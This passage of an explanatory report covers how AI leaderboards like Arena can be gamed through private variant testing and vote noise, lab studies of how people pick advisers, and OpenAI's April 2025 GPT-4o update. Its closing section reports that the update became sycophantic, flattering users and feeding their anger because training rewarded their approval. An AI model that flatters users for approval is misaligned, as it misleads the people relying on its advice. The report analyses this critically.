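Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long-context tasks* (2025) found that the model's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's label, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*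 points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

The episode suggests that tuning a model to please voters can raise it many places in the ranking. It can't show how much of the difference came from style, since the two versions may also have differed in substance.

### The best of 27 variants

Later that month, Singh and colleagues published an audit of Arena that covered 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of its thirteen authors worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed that some of them had submitted models, and said that this experience had prompted the study.

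The audit found that some developers tested many unreleased variants of a model under false names and published a score only for the one they chose. Singh and colleagues collected random contests from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out who owned the anonymous models. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates quality even when the variants are identical. Each score is the model's true strength plus an error from the limited number of votes, which is as likely to be upward as downward. A developer who tests 27 equally good variants and keeps the top score is choosing the one with the most favorable error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true strength.

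Picking the best of 27 tests would exaggerate a model's score by about two standard errors, which is normally the size of the published margin of error. In September a model with 2,906 votes had a margin of ±11 points, so the best of 27 such tests would be about 11 points too high. With around 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires, the margin and the exaggeration would both be nearer 20 points. Eleven points is a trivial difference in win rate, but it would have lifted the tenth model on the November list to fourth.

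Singh and colleagues tried this on the site. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different variants of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of this second gap may reflect a real difference between the variants. If variants differ, a developer who picks the top scorer gets a model that voters like better, as well as a lucky score. Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so they could not measure how much Meta gained from picking a better model or from luck.

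### Unequal data

Each contest also gives a developer a real user's question, which can help it prepare for later contests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models whose trained parameters anyone can download had received 29.7% between them. This was partly because Arena showed some companies' models far more often. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, took part in more than 3.3%.

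To test how much such data helps, they trained three versions of a small model, with Arena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each version with a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data led the judge to prefer the model's answers more often, but it did not improve the model's knowledge as measured by MMLU.

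Repeated questions may explain some of the benefit. Of the questions that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

The audit also found that Arena had all but stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement matters because the Bradley-Terry method uses results against shared opponents to rank models that have never been paired with each other. This works only if the contests stay similar, and Arena's have changed. English fell from over 80% of questions to nearly 50% in under two years. A model that is good at Russian but was retired early would keep a score from when few people asked questions in Russian. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

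### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the findings. It said every developer could privately test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy LMArena had published in March 2024, and that LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. These points answer the charge of favouritism better than the charge of secrecy. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear.

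LMArena objected that the claimed 100-point advantage came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores themselves. The objection is sound. The paper is also inconsistent about the result, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which looks reasonable because the simple calculation above gives 12 or 13.

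LMArena added that the exaggeration disappears as new votes come in. This is also correct, because the new votes were not used to select the model. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would halve the error, and a total of 30,000 would reduce it to about one point. But the press reports a new model's rank when it first appears, which is when the error is largest.

LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. That is consistent with Singh and colleagues' point that noise alone can put four models between two identical copies. A reader who looks only at ranks will not see the margins of error.

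The disagreement over data shares is largely about definitions. LMArena said that open models took part in 40.9% of contests, not 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models and leaves out those, like Llama, whose parameters are public but whose training data and methods are not. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models like Llama, or 38.6% together, which is close to LMArena's number. LMArena said it showed leading models more often so that visitors would get better answers.

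Finally, LMArena pointed out that the training experiment was scored on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions graded by an AI judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's ranking. But that correlation comes from models that nobody had trained for the experiment, and it could weaken once developers train for the test. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can raise a model's score from an AI judge, but not how many points it would add on Arena.

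### The rules since April 2026

Arena has since adopted some of the proposals. The table compares what Singh and colleagues asked for with Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026.

| Singh and colleagues' proposal | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the developer sees the results for an unreleased model, and it can withdraw the model during the test |
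| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Developers may test several variants, within Arena's capacity |
| Retire the same share of commercial and open models | No such rule |
| Choose contests so as to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, but Arena may show new and leading ones more often |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

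The most useful change for readers is a "preliminary" label on some scores. In 2025, LMArena planned to use the label only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Under the 2026 policy, it applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, and it stays until enough new votes come in. Arena doesn't say how many votes are enough. In September, IT之家 reported that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was in eighth place with a preliminary score.

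Arena has also closed the loophole that Meta used. A developer that wants a public score for a model just before its release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This guarantee doesn't cover apps, which may give the model different standing instructions from those the developer chose for the test. Many entries also have labels such as "High" or "Max", which refer to how much effort the model puts into an answer. A free product may run the same model at a lower setting.

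Arena still gives developers conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models, so the unequal supply of data that Singh and colleagues described could continue.

### How few votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes they would have to delete to change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. In a set of 57,477 older votes from Arena, deleting two changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another.

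In both deleted votes, the second-placed model had lost to very weak models, ranked 43rd and 45th. A result changes a Bradley-Terry score more when the method had assigned it a low probability. A visitor who clicked on the wrong answer, or who had unusual taste, could therefore have kept the model out of first place.

This is a worst case, since Huang and colleagues searched for the two votes that mattered most, and deleting two at random would almost certainly not have changed the leader. The two versions of GPT-4 were also practically tied. Close contests are fragile in other fields too. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a historical ranking of the American professional league. Changing the leader was much harder on MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, where Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The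 difference may be partly due to the judges' expertise, or to MT-bench having only six models to compare.

Deliberate interference is a separate risk. Huang and colleagues cite a finding by Min and colleagues that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. They also cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing a tenth of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Because some visitors vote carelessly, a shift like this could happen without anyone intending it.

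The exact order near the top is almost useless to someone choosing an adviser, but the broader ranking is more useful. A model 200 points below the leader would lose to it in about three of every four comparisons, and neither a few odd votes nor choosing the best result from 27 tests could explain a gap that large.

### Who pays Arena

Arena makes money by selling detailed evaluations, based on visitors' votes, to AI developers and other businesses, including companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June, more than three times the December figure. Customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur. Asplund, in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, reports that Arena was valued at $1.7 billion in January.

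Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest because they take payment from the companies whose debt they rate. There is no evidence here that payment has bought any developer a better rank. Selling one directly would be hard, because voters don't know whose answers they are reading and Arena has published its ranking software and a fraction of its data. The conflict is more likely to affect the rules. Arena decides how many variants a developer may test, whether bad results stay private and how often each model appears. Stricter rules on each of these would inconvenience its largest potential customers. Angelopoulos describes Arena as a free and independent platform that its voters help to sustain, and without the revenue the ranking might not exist.

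### Whether people choose by rank

Rankings affect which models people choose only if people follow them. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they pick models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and one said 90% of their use came from recommendations. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, though one might expect computer science researchers to use them more than almost anyone. One had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab.

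All eight participants distrusted the rankings, and Sadeghi and colleagues call it a paradox that they used them anyway. This is less striking than it sounds, because only three described using a leaderboard to narrow down their options, and the five who barely knew of leaderboards can't have depended on them much. The interviewer also showed participants examples of leaderboards, so they may have formed some of their opinions on the spot, including their unanimous preference for rankings by human vote over fixed tests. One reason they gave for that preference was that votes come from real users' questions, which is true, but those users can still misjudge the answers.

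Participants' requests are more informative because they show what a ranking would need to include to be useful. Seven wanted the cost of each model, five wanted separate results for different tasks, and four wanted to know who the voters were. Participants also asked for margins of error and for rates of failure and invented facts. IT之家 now includes prices and margins of error in its weekly tables. People seeking advice would benefit more from knowing who voted and how often the winning answers were false.

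Eight interviews show very little about how common any of this is. Even if the eight had been a random sample, seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share from 47% to nearly 100%. But Sadeghi and colleagues recruited them through one Canadian university and by asking participants to suggest others, which tends to find people with many colleagues to consult. One researcher, who regularly used leaderboards, conducted and coded all the interviews.

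A ranking can also influence people who never look at it, through recommendations. If one member of a lab uses the leaderboard to choose a model and nine others copy that choice, those nine will truthfully say that they followed a colleague. Interviewers would have to trace each recommendation to its origin to detect the ranking's influence.

There is little large-scale evidence. Sadeghi and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the effect of leaderboards on researchers' practice was still unknown, and called for surveys and studies of behaviour. Judging by the consumer figures, rank seems to have little direct influence on the public. No OpenAI model was in the general top ten in September or November, and Anthropic had six of the ten places in November, yet ChatGPT was far more widely used than Claude in both the Pew and Zou surveys. The surveys came months before those rankings, and ChatGPT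 was already popular before either, so this comparison can't rule out a smaller effect on people choosing for the first time or thinking of switching.

One hint of influence in the other direction is a February 2025 Bloomberg headline, "Before DeepSeek blew up, Chatbot Arena announced its arrival". A good rank may have helped the Chinese chatbot become known, or it may equally have been an early sign of a quality that people would have noticed anyway.

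A better test would compare new models that are practically tied, because noise in the scores largely decides which one ranks higher. If the higher-ranked model regularly gained more users over the following weeks, rank itself would be the likely cause. This test would need usage figures that most companies keep private.

The ranking probably affects the companies more than their customers. Singh and colleagues say that developers often end up with several versions of a model that are about equally good, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one they release. Meta's 27 variants and Arena's revenue indicate that developers care a lot about these votes. People who have never heard of Arena may therefore be using a model that its developer chose because Arena's visitors liked its answers, perhaps including flattering ones.

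## Laboratory experiments on choosing between advisers

Surveys and rankings do not show how well people would choose if they tried, because nobody knows how good each adviser was on each person's questions. In a laboratory, researchers can fix an adviser's accuracy, control what participants learn about the adviser, and see whom they consult next.

### The judge-advisor design

Many of these experiments use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant (the judge) first answers a question alone, then sees an adviser's answer and gives a final one. Some experiments then reveal the correct answer. After several rounds with each of two advisers, the participant chooses which one to consult on each new question. Researchers measure reliance by the change between the first and final answers, and selection by the choice of adviser, though many studies leave out the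 choice.

When the answers are numbers, researchers measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 140 pounds, the adviser's estimate is 160, and the final answer is 146. The person has moved 6 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. Ignoring the advice scores 0, and adopting it completely scores 1. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people usually move only 30% to 35% of the way, although going halfway is generally best when the adviser is a randomly chosen person. The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first guess, so it can't measure cases of exact agreement, and agreement matters a lot when people choose between advisers.

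Weight of advice, which measures how far people move their estimates toward advice, doesn't measure which adviser they would choose. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, people forecasting world events preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences didn't affect how far each kind of advice persuaded them. That depended mainly on how close the advice was to their own first estimate and how confident the adviser was.

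### An accurate adviser or an agreeing one

In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (2024), Jaquiery and Yeung ran nine experiments in which participants chose an adviser. They recruited 416 people online and analysed the results from 360 of them. The advisers were simple computer programs, and the researchers set how often each one was right or agreed with the participant.

Three experiments used a dots task. Two boxes appeared for 0.3 seconds, and participants judged which contained more dots. The software adjusted the difficulty so that participants working alone were right about 71% of the time. They answered 60 questions with each adviser, then chose which adviser to use for each of another 60 questions (30 in one experiment).

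The other six experiments used a dates task, in which participants decided whether an event, such as the first four-minute mile, happened before or after a given year. They were right 59% of the time. They answered only 15 questions with each adviser and chose between advisers only ten times. To compare an accurate adviser with an agreeing one, Jaquiery and Yeung had participants mark the event on a timeline instead. In half of the dates experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each question while getting to know the advisers.

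The table shows how often participants chose the first adviser in each pair, with the number of participants in brackets. An asterisk marks results that could easily occur by chance if participants had no preference.

| Pair of advisers | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% (50) | 45%* (28) | 67% (34) |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% (50) | 63% (35) | 52%* (39) |
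| Accurate or agreeing | 54%* (64) | 49%* (29) | 83% (31) |

In the last row, the accurate adviser's estimates on the timeline were about 4 years from the true date on average, and the agreeing adviser's were about 16 years off. Participants who never saw the correct answers chose each adviser about half the time, while those who did chose the accurate one 83% of the time.

Choices split evenly overall, but not everyone was indifferent. Some people chose the accurate adviser every time, others chose the agreeing one every time, and the rest fell in between. Each person took part in only one experiment, so it's unclear whether a preference for agreement is a lasting trait. The evidence that feedback removes this preference is weaker than it looks in the table, because the difference between 63% and 52% could be due to chance.

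Preferring an adviser who agrees is not foolish in itself. If a question has two possible answers and the two parties make their mistakes independently, a person who is right with probability p and an adviser who is right with probability a will agree with probability

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

In the dots task, participants were right 71% of the time on their own. An adviser who was right 80% of the time agreed with them on 62.6% of questions, and one who was right 60% of the time agreed on 54.2%. Agreement was therefore a clue to accuracy, which probably explains how participants picked the better adviser 57% of the time without seeing any correct answers. Choosing that way gives advice that is right 71.4% of the time, only slightly more than the 70% from choosing an adviser at random.

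Agreement is a weaker clue to an adviser's accuracy when the person knows less. The gap in agreement between two advisers equals the gap in their accuracy multiplied by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the person's own answer is right. This multiplier was 0.42 in the dots task but only 0.18 in the dates task, where the better adviser agreed with participants only about four percentage points more often. Over 15 questions with each adviser, luck alone would typically shift that difference by about 18 points, so participants had almost no chance of noticing it.

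Someone who is wrong more often than right will agree more often with the worse adviser. A person who gets 40% of yes-or-no questions right, perhaps because of a common misconception, will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 44% of the questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 48%. The Isa question in the Which? test is an example, because the tools that got it wrong were the ones that accepted the user's figure of £25,000.

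Agreement is also not evidence of accuracy when the adviser copies the user's opinion, as flattering chatbots can. In the dots task, the agreeing adviser backed the participant's first answer 80% of the time, whether that answer was right or wrong. Its advice was therefore right only 62.6% of the time, less often than the participants' own first answers.

### Better most of the time, but worse on average

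Even people who see the results of advice can learn to prefer the wrong adviser if its rare failures are severe. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 online participants. In the first, experienced participants who gave advice on choosing between lotteries tended to favour the one that paid more in most rounds, even when it paid less on average.

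The other four studies paired this human advice with an algorithm. Participants chose repeatedly between lotteries whose odds and prizes they didn't know. Some algorithms were designed to recommend the lottery with the highest average payoff, and others the lottery that was better most of the time. Participants learned to prefer whichever adviser, human or algorithm, pushed them further towards the lottery that was better most of the time. This often overturned their initial preference for one kind of adviser. The strength of the pattern depended on how easily they could tell which adviser was better most of the time.

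One adviser can usually outperform another and still be the worse choice. In a hypothetical example, one adviser always recommends a safe option, and the other always recommends a risky one.

| Adviser | Payoff in nine rounds out of ten | Payoff in the tenth | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | £10 | £10 | £10.00 |
| Risky | £12 | −£20 | £8.80 |

The risky adviser does better in 90% of rounds but earns about £120 less over a hundred rounds. Someone who tries it for ten rounds has a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of ten) of never seeing the loss. People who do see it may still not give it enough weight. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes the tendency to underweight rare events as one of the most robust findings about decisions based on experience.

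Health advice can have the same structure. A chatbot that tells everyone with a headache to rest will be right nearly every time and save many people a wasted appointment. A more cautious one will send some healthy people to a doctor and occasionally catch a brain haemorrhage. The first chatbot will look better to most users from their own experience, and it will also look better on a track record that counts correct answers without weighing the harm from wrong ones.

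People may choose differently if they know what an adviser is trying to achieve. In *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer found that most people were willing from the start to let an algorithm choose lotteries for them if it maximised the expected payoff, but that noticeably fewer trusted one that tried to predict what they would have chosen themselves. This suggests that the bias towards frequent winners comes partly from having to judge an adviser by its results alone, although no single experiment described here compared the two situations directly.

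### Paying for advice after a lucky success

In *Would you Pay for Transparently Useless Advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015) found that people would pay for worthless predictions of coin flips after seeing only a few correct ones. Participants who did well on a test of statistics were as likely to pay as those who did badly.

In *When Transparency Fails*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) repeated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore. Each student bet on five coin flips and had five sealed envelopes, each with a prediction for one flip. Opening an envelope before the flip cost 10 points, and opening it afterwards was free. The students usually supplied the coins, and a different volunteer flipped each time, so they had little reason to suspect a trick. Explaining that the predictions themselves were random made students significantly less willing to pay after a streak of correct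 predictions. The explanation was less effective when the 10 points went to charity, perhaps because some students felt that a good deed would keep the luck going.

Chance can also produce satisfied users. If 1,000 people each ask an adviser five yes-or-no questions and it guesses at random, about 31 of them will get five correct answers. Those people will have good reason to recommend the adviser, and their friends won't hear from the others, who each got at least one wrong answer.

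*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) tested how luck affects demand for advice that has real value. In Toulouse, 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. In each round, a new cartoon robot offered advice. Half the robots were always right, and the other half were right only half the time. The first piece of advice in each round was free and the second cost 5 points, while a correct guess earned 500.

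Between 22% and 34% of participants, depending on the version, either always bought advice or never did. After a correct guess, the others tended to repeat their last decision to buy or not buy. After a wrong guess, they were about as likely to change that decision as to repeat it. A correct guess in one round gave no information about the next robot, so this habit could not improve their guesses. Someone who keeps using a chatbot because it gave a good answer last month can make a similar mistake if the company has since replaced the model.

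Participants also bought too little advice. When there were six green balls, a robot whose free advice was green had a 55% chance of being perfect, because perfect robots give green advice more often than faulty ones. Its next answer would be right 77% of the time, while always guessing green would be right 60% of the time. That improvement was worth about 86 points and the advice cost 5, yet participants in the standard one-robot version bought it only 55% of the time.

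In two versions, Bregolin and colleagues asked participants to estimate the probability that the robot was perfect. About half never changed their estimate in response to its advice, and those who thought more highly of the robot were no more likely to buy. Participants earned nothing for accurate estimates, so some may have answered carelessly. Still, the result suggests that people's stated opinions of an adviser may not predict whether they will pay for it.

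### Errors on other tasks

People who use one chatbot for many purposes have to decide which of its mistakes are relevant. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a farming game. The 611 participants predicted how much water two invented crops needed, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. They received a helpful rule of thumb for one crop but had to work out the pattern for the other themselves. After seeing the AI system's past errors on each crop and practising with feedback, they decided for each crop whether to use their own prediction or the system's.

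The AI system's predictions for the easy crop were typically off by 2.5 units, while participants' own were off by about 8 or 9. Participants used the system's prediction for the easy crop 46% of the time when it also predicted the hard crop well, but 35% of the time when it made large errors on the hard crop, although it was equally good on the easy one in both cases. In a second version, with rarer but larger random errors in the environment, the figures were 52% and 41%. Errors on the easy crop, however, could make people more willing to use the system for the hard one, perhaps because its skill there stood out by contrast.

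Participants had a separate record for each crop, so errors on one shouldn't have affected their use of the system for the other. Outside the laboratory, the same reaction is sometimes sensible. Someone who sees a chatbot make a bad mistake about tax and knows nothing about its record on pensions has some reason to be more careful about pensions too, since the same model answers both. That reason weakens once they have good evidence about its record on pensions.

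### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known findings about machine advice seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it over a less accurate human forecaster. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described algorithm appreciation, in which people rely more on advice when they believe it came from an algorithm. In one of their experiments, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice, 163 pounds. On average, participants moved their estimates 45% of the way toward the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from other people.

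The main difference is whether people had seen the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups in the 2015 experiments, who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, chose it more often than the human. People favored the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate, because people tend to overrate their own judgment. Experience also made a difference, since national security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their answers less accurate.

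New users may therefore trust an AI adviser at first and then overreact to the first mistake they notice. But they will notice few mistakes in advice they can't check, so that trust could last a long time. Users could leave a chatbot that makes obvious arithmetic errors for one that makes more serious but less noticeable errors about medicines.

### Choosing an adviser for personal dilemmas

On many personal questions there is no correct answer, so accuracy can't settle which adviser is better. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 British and American participants eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. A questionnaire about each participant's values determined which option those values favoured. Three AI advisers, known only by their colours, then replied:

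- one recommended the favoured option and gave reasons that matched the participant's values;
- one recommended the favoured option but gave reasons based on the competing value;
- one recommended the other option and gave reasons that matched the participant's values.

Participants were asked which adviser they would want to consult on a similar decision. They chose the one that matched their concerns but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that matched both 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative view if it appeals to things they care about.

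A less flattering explanation is that participants may simply have wanted an adviser that agreed with them. Two advisers always recommended the favoured option, so people who wanted that recommendation could split their choices between them, while people who wanted the other recommendation had only one adviser to choose. Overall, 60% of choices went to an adviser that recommended the favoured option. A wish for agreement would produce the same totals if participants leaned towards the other option on 40% of the dilemmas. The advisers' replies depended on the questionnaire scores, not on participants' own answers to the dilemmas. Asking participants for a first answer, as the judge-advisor design does, would help to separate the two explanations.

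Participants then considered new tasks, including replying to a hostile comment, dividing up a charitable donation and screening job candidates. They could consult one of the three advisers, let one act for them, or refuse all three. They refused all three 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted and 38% of the time when it would act. They refused 27% of the time when an adviser would draft a message that they could edit, although these choices involved different situations.

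The earlier preference largely disappeared in these new tasks. Among people willing to let an adviser act, each of the three received about a third of the choices. People may want different things from an adviser than from an agent acting for them, but participants also chose without seeing how the advisers would handle the new tasks. The tasks were hypothetical, so refusals might be more or less common if an AI system could really send the message.

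### Consulting several AI systems

Someone who can't tell which adviser is best can ask several. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave participants in Japan advice from one, three or five AI systems. Of the experiment's 348 participants, 260 took part in the comparison of panel sizes. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. Each AI system was right 70% of the time, and participants averaged 64% before seeing any advice.

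On the income task, final accuracy was 73.7% with three systems and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68% with three and 64% with one. On the reoffending task, three systems and one showed no clear difference. Five systems were no better than three on any task.

If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five advisers, this rises to 83.7%. When all three agree, they are right 93% of the time. If they always make the same errors, their unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser's. The systems in the experiment learned from the same set of cases, so their errors probably overlapped. Commercial chatbots' errors may overlap too, because companies train them on much of the same public text. Agreement between ChatGPT and Gemini is therefore weaker evidence than agreement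 between two people who reached their opinions separately.

Unanimity strongly influenced participants. The table covers income cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority answer of three AI systems.

| What the participant did | All three systems agreed | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the majority was right | 90% | 46% |
| Kept their own correct answer when the majority was wrong | 21% | 60% |

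A single dissenting system made people much better at holding on to a correct answer but less willing to accept a correction. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. With five systems, advice improved accuracy when the systems split four to one but not when they split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba think the near-even splits confused people.

Consulting several systems can therefore help, but a person still has to decide what to do when the systems disagree. Even when it isn't clear which system is right, the person can use the disagreement to identify questions worth checking elsewhere. But few people currently get this benefit, since most AI search users in the Which? survey didn't regularly compare tools.

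### Programmed advisers and real AI systems

Most of these experiments did not use AI products like those people consult at home.

| Experiment | Where the advice came from | What participants could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Jaquiery and Yeung | Programs with preset accuracy and agreement | Which adviser to consult |
| *Learning to choose between advisors* | Experienced participants and lottery algorithms | Which adviser to follow |
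| Bregolin and colleagues | Programs presented as robots | Whether to buy advice |
| Powdthavee and colleagues | Random predictions in envelopes | Whether to pay for a prediction |
| Erlei and colleagues (2024) | A formula with preset errors | Whether to use the AI system |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Small trained models, with explanations by GPT-4o | Only how far to follow the advice |
| Park and colleagues | Replies that a language model wrote in advance | Which adviser to consult or let act |

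Programmed advisers are useful because researchers know exactly how good they are and can change one quality at a time. The arithmetic of agreement applies to any adviser whose errors are independent of the user's, and rare, serious failures are hard to learn about whoever gives the advice. Feedback probably helps with real chatbots too, since Jones and colleagues found that it had a large effect when a real language model argued with students.

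The percentages are much less likely to carry over. In the dates task, participants who received feedback learned the answer within seconds and could compare two advisers on similar questions. Someone asking about a pension may wait 20 years for the result. The programs in that task gave only a date or the word "before" or "after", while a chatbot gives fluent reasons for both right and wrong answers, which probably makes a weak adviser harder to spot. But a chatbot's user can ask for sources and check them, which participants in these experiments couldn't do.

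Preferences between real AI systems and human advisers can also change from one year to the next. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a news article a human had written, then gave them advice from GPT-4, fellow students or experts in linguistics. Students gave GPT-4's advice more weight than their peers', and their estimates improved mainly when they relied on good advice. Students in the first sessions relied on GPT-4 more than students in later sessions relied on the linguists. But when the researchers tested GPT-4 again in the later sessions, students relied on it less than on the linguists. Fu and Hanaki attribute the reversal to changing beliefs about how well AI can detect AI-written text.

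## GPT-4o and GPT-5: when users' approval guides the choice

Unlike researchers running an experiment, the developer of a commercial chatbot decides how agreeable it is partly by looking at which answers users like. OpenAI has published accounts of how this went wrong in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

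At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name. Someone who picked ChatGPT in March because it seemed frank could have been using a sycophantic model by the end of April without having switched.

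OpenAI's early assessment was that user ratings were part of the cause. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

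Changing how much users' approval counts towards the reward can change which kind of answer training favours. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.88 to 0.74. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.70. The switch comes at 37.5%, so a developer could raise the weight on approval several times while training still favours the frank answer, then get a very different model from one more increase.

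OpenAI also used approval to decide whether to release the update. It gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used it. These results were good, as were those of most automated tests. Some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, since a model that has learned to win users' approval will do well when users rate it.

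### GPT-5 and the end of the model menu

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and four other models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Some of the old models were reasoning models, which take longer because they work through a problem in steps before answering. GPT-5 combined a quick model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router based its choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on which responses users preferred and when they switched models, as well as on measured correctness. Paying users could still select the reasoning model themselves.

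GPT-5 was also less flattering. On prompts OpenAI had written to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce users' satisfaction.

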